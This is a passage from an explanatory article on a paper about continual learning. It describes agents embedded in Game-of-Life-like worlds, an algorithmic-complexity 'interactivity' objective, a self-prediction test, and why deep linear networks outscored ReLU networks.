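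Lewandowski and colleagues instead make the agent a part of its world, so the world is always larger than the agent, however much the agent grows. Their example of a suitable world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite this simple rule, cells can be arranged to carry out any computer program. The researchers use the game only to show that such worlds exist, and do not propose building agents in it.

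An agent in this world is a finite patch of cells. Some cells receive input, some give output, and the rest hold the agent's internal state, which corresponds to the weights of a network. The same rule that updates every other cell also carries out the agent's learning and choices. In computer science terms, the agent is an automaton, a machine with a fixed, finite set of internal states.

The authors prove that, if everything that affects the patch arrives through its input cells, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process. This is the standard description of an agent that must act on a limited view of a world whose next state follows from its present one. Here the possible states of the world are countably infinite. Each has a finite number of black cells, so the states could be listed in order, but the list would never end. An agent with ten internal cells has 1,024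 internal states, and adding more cells still gives a finite number. Without new input, the ten-cell agent must repeat an internal state within 1,024 steps and then loop.

None of this shows that the agent has to keep learning. If it were rewarded for every step on which its output cells stayed white, it could learn to keep them white and then stop learning, however large the world was. The need to keep learning has to come from the agent's goal, and the authors propose a new goal.

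### Interactivity

They call the goal interactivity, and define it using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. If K stands for this length, then

I = K(future) − K(future | past)

The future here is everything the agent receives and does over a chosen number of steps, and the past is everything before that. The second term is the length of the shortest program that can produce the future given the past. Interactivity is therefore how much knowing the past shortens the program needed to produce the future.

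Suppose an agent outputs one binary digit per step, and we look at the next 1,000 steps:

| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | a few dozen bits | a few dozen bits or fewer | close to 0 |
| Coin flips | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | close to 0 |
| Repeats its last 1,000 coin flips | about 1,000 bits | a few dozen bits | almost 1,000 |

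Constant behaviour scores badly because there is almost nothing to describe, and random behaviour does too because the past doesn't help describe it. A high score requires complicated behaviour that follows from what came before.

The last row is a problem for the definition because an agent that stores a long random sequence and plays it repeatedly gets an excellent score without adapting to anything. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as a speculative, philosophical thesis, and the looping agent is a good reason to treat it as speculative.

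They also prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity rises with its capacity, C. The maximum lies between some fixed fraction of C and C, give or take a constant. The upper limit holds because a small machine cannot generate a very complex sequence. This argument is most convincing when the agent generates the whole sequence, but the definition also counts the agent's inputs, which a complicated world can make complex whatever the agent's size.

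A further theorem states that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. For the automaton, though, stopping learning means freezing its entire internal state, including any memory. A language model with fixed weights and a growing context is still changing its internal state, so this theorem doesn't count against the companies' bet. A separate argument, for agents that learn by adjusting weights, depends on how the authors measure interactivity in practice.

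### A game of self-prediction

No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so the authors use prediction error instead. They give the agent a value function that predicts the agent's future behaviour, whereas the one in the nine-square grid estimated future reward. Behaviour counts as complex if this predictor gets it wrong. To estimate interactivity, they compare a frozen copy of the predictor with a copy that keeps learning.

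The test has no outside world at all. The agent observes only its own last action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers, and repeats the following steps:

1. The policy plans a sequence of ten actions.
2. The frozen copy predicts along the sequence, and the agent adds up its squared errors.
3. The other copy does the same, but learns after every action.
4. The policy adjusts its weights to widen the gap between the two totals.
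5. The agent takes one action, and the actual predictor learns from it.

If the frozen copy's squared errors on three actions are 4, 4 and 4, and the learning copy's are 4, 1 and 0.25, the score is 12 − 5.25 = 6.75. Constant actions soon give both copies errors of zero, and random actions give both similarly large errors, so neither kind of action scores well. The looping agent also scores poorly if the predictor can learn the loop, because from then on the frozen copy is just as accurate. In this respect the practical measure is better than the formal definition.

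It also explains why the agent can't stop learning. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the policy stops learning, its actions follow a fixed rule that the predictor may eventually learn to predict, so the policy has to keep finding behaviour that is new to the predictor but still learnable.

Lewandowski and colleagues tried two kinds of policy network, both with up to four layers. Networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative, soon collapsed, and their actions had no predictable pattern. The other kind was a deep linear network, which leaves out the nonlinear step and multiplies its input by one table of weights after another. It sustained its interactivity, with actions that rose and fell in slowly changing waves. Making it wider helped slightly and making it deeper helped a lot, although the scores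 also swung more. The authors present these results as curves with error bars and give no table of scores or significance test.

Extra layers let a linear network change faster during training, although they don't let it compute anything new, because multiplying the tables together gives a single table. For example, a single weight of 6 becomes 6.1 if training raises it by 0.1. Two layers with weights of 2 and 3 also multiply their input by 6, but raising each weight by 0.1 gives 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51. The authors attribute the improvement to this faster change.

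The paper gives two possible explanations for the failure of the ReLU networks. One is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn new things. Continual backprop is meant to solve this problem, and earlier work had found that linear networks avoid it. The other is the training method. To improve the policy, the algorithm has to trace the effect of every weight through ten planned actions, which gives a four-layer network an effective depth of 40. Training at that depth can be unstable, particularly for nonlinear networks. The first explanation would matter for continual learning generally and the second mostly for this algorithm, but the experiment can't show which is responsible. Running the test on ReLU networks with continual backprop would help, but the paper leaves such methods for later work.

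The predictor was linear in every run, which may also have favoured linear policies. A ReLU network can represent a linear policy, so it could produce the same waves, but training had to find them among many patterns that a linear model cannot predict.

### What a good score would mean

An advantage of this test of continual learning is that the agent produces the changes itself, and a better learner faces a harder task. In Meyer's changing grids, researchers had to set the walls to move every 40,000 steps. The test also needs no outside data, and anyone with a modern graphics processor can repeat the experiments in less than a day. Larger versions would need much more computation, however. The authors estimate that doubling both the number of planned actions and the depth of the network would require about eight times as much.

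The authors also speculate that an agent able to sustain a certain level of interactivity can learn any behaviour that requires no more than that, including behaviour that earns reward. The agent that did best on their interactivity test, a deep linear network, seems to be a counterexample. A linear network of any depth cannot learn to turn left when two lights match and right when they differ, because no weighted sum of the two signals separates the cases. A small ReLU network learns this easily, and most practical agents need to be able to do it.

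So a high score doesn't guarantee practical ability, though it might still be a useful sign of it among networks that can represent the task. Researchers could test this by ranking several continual-learning methods by interactivity, then checking whether the ranking holds for reward in changing environments, such as Meyer's grids. Lewandowski and colleagues also suggest using interactivity as an extra reward to encourage an agent to explore. They have not yet tried this, and it would require the agent to learn a model of its surroundings or estimate interactivity directly.
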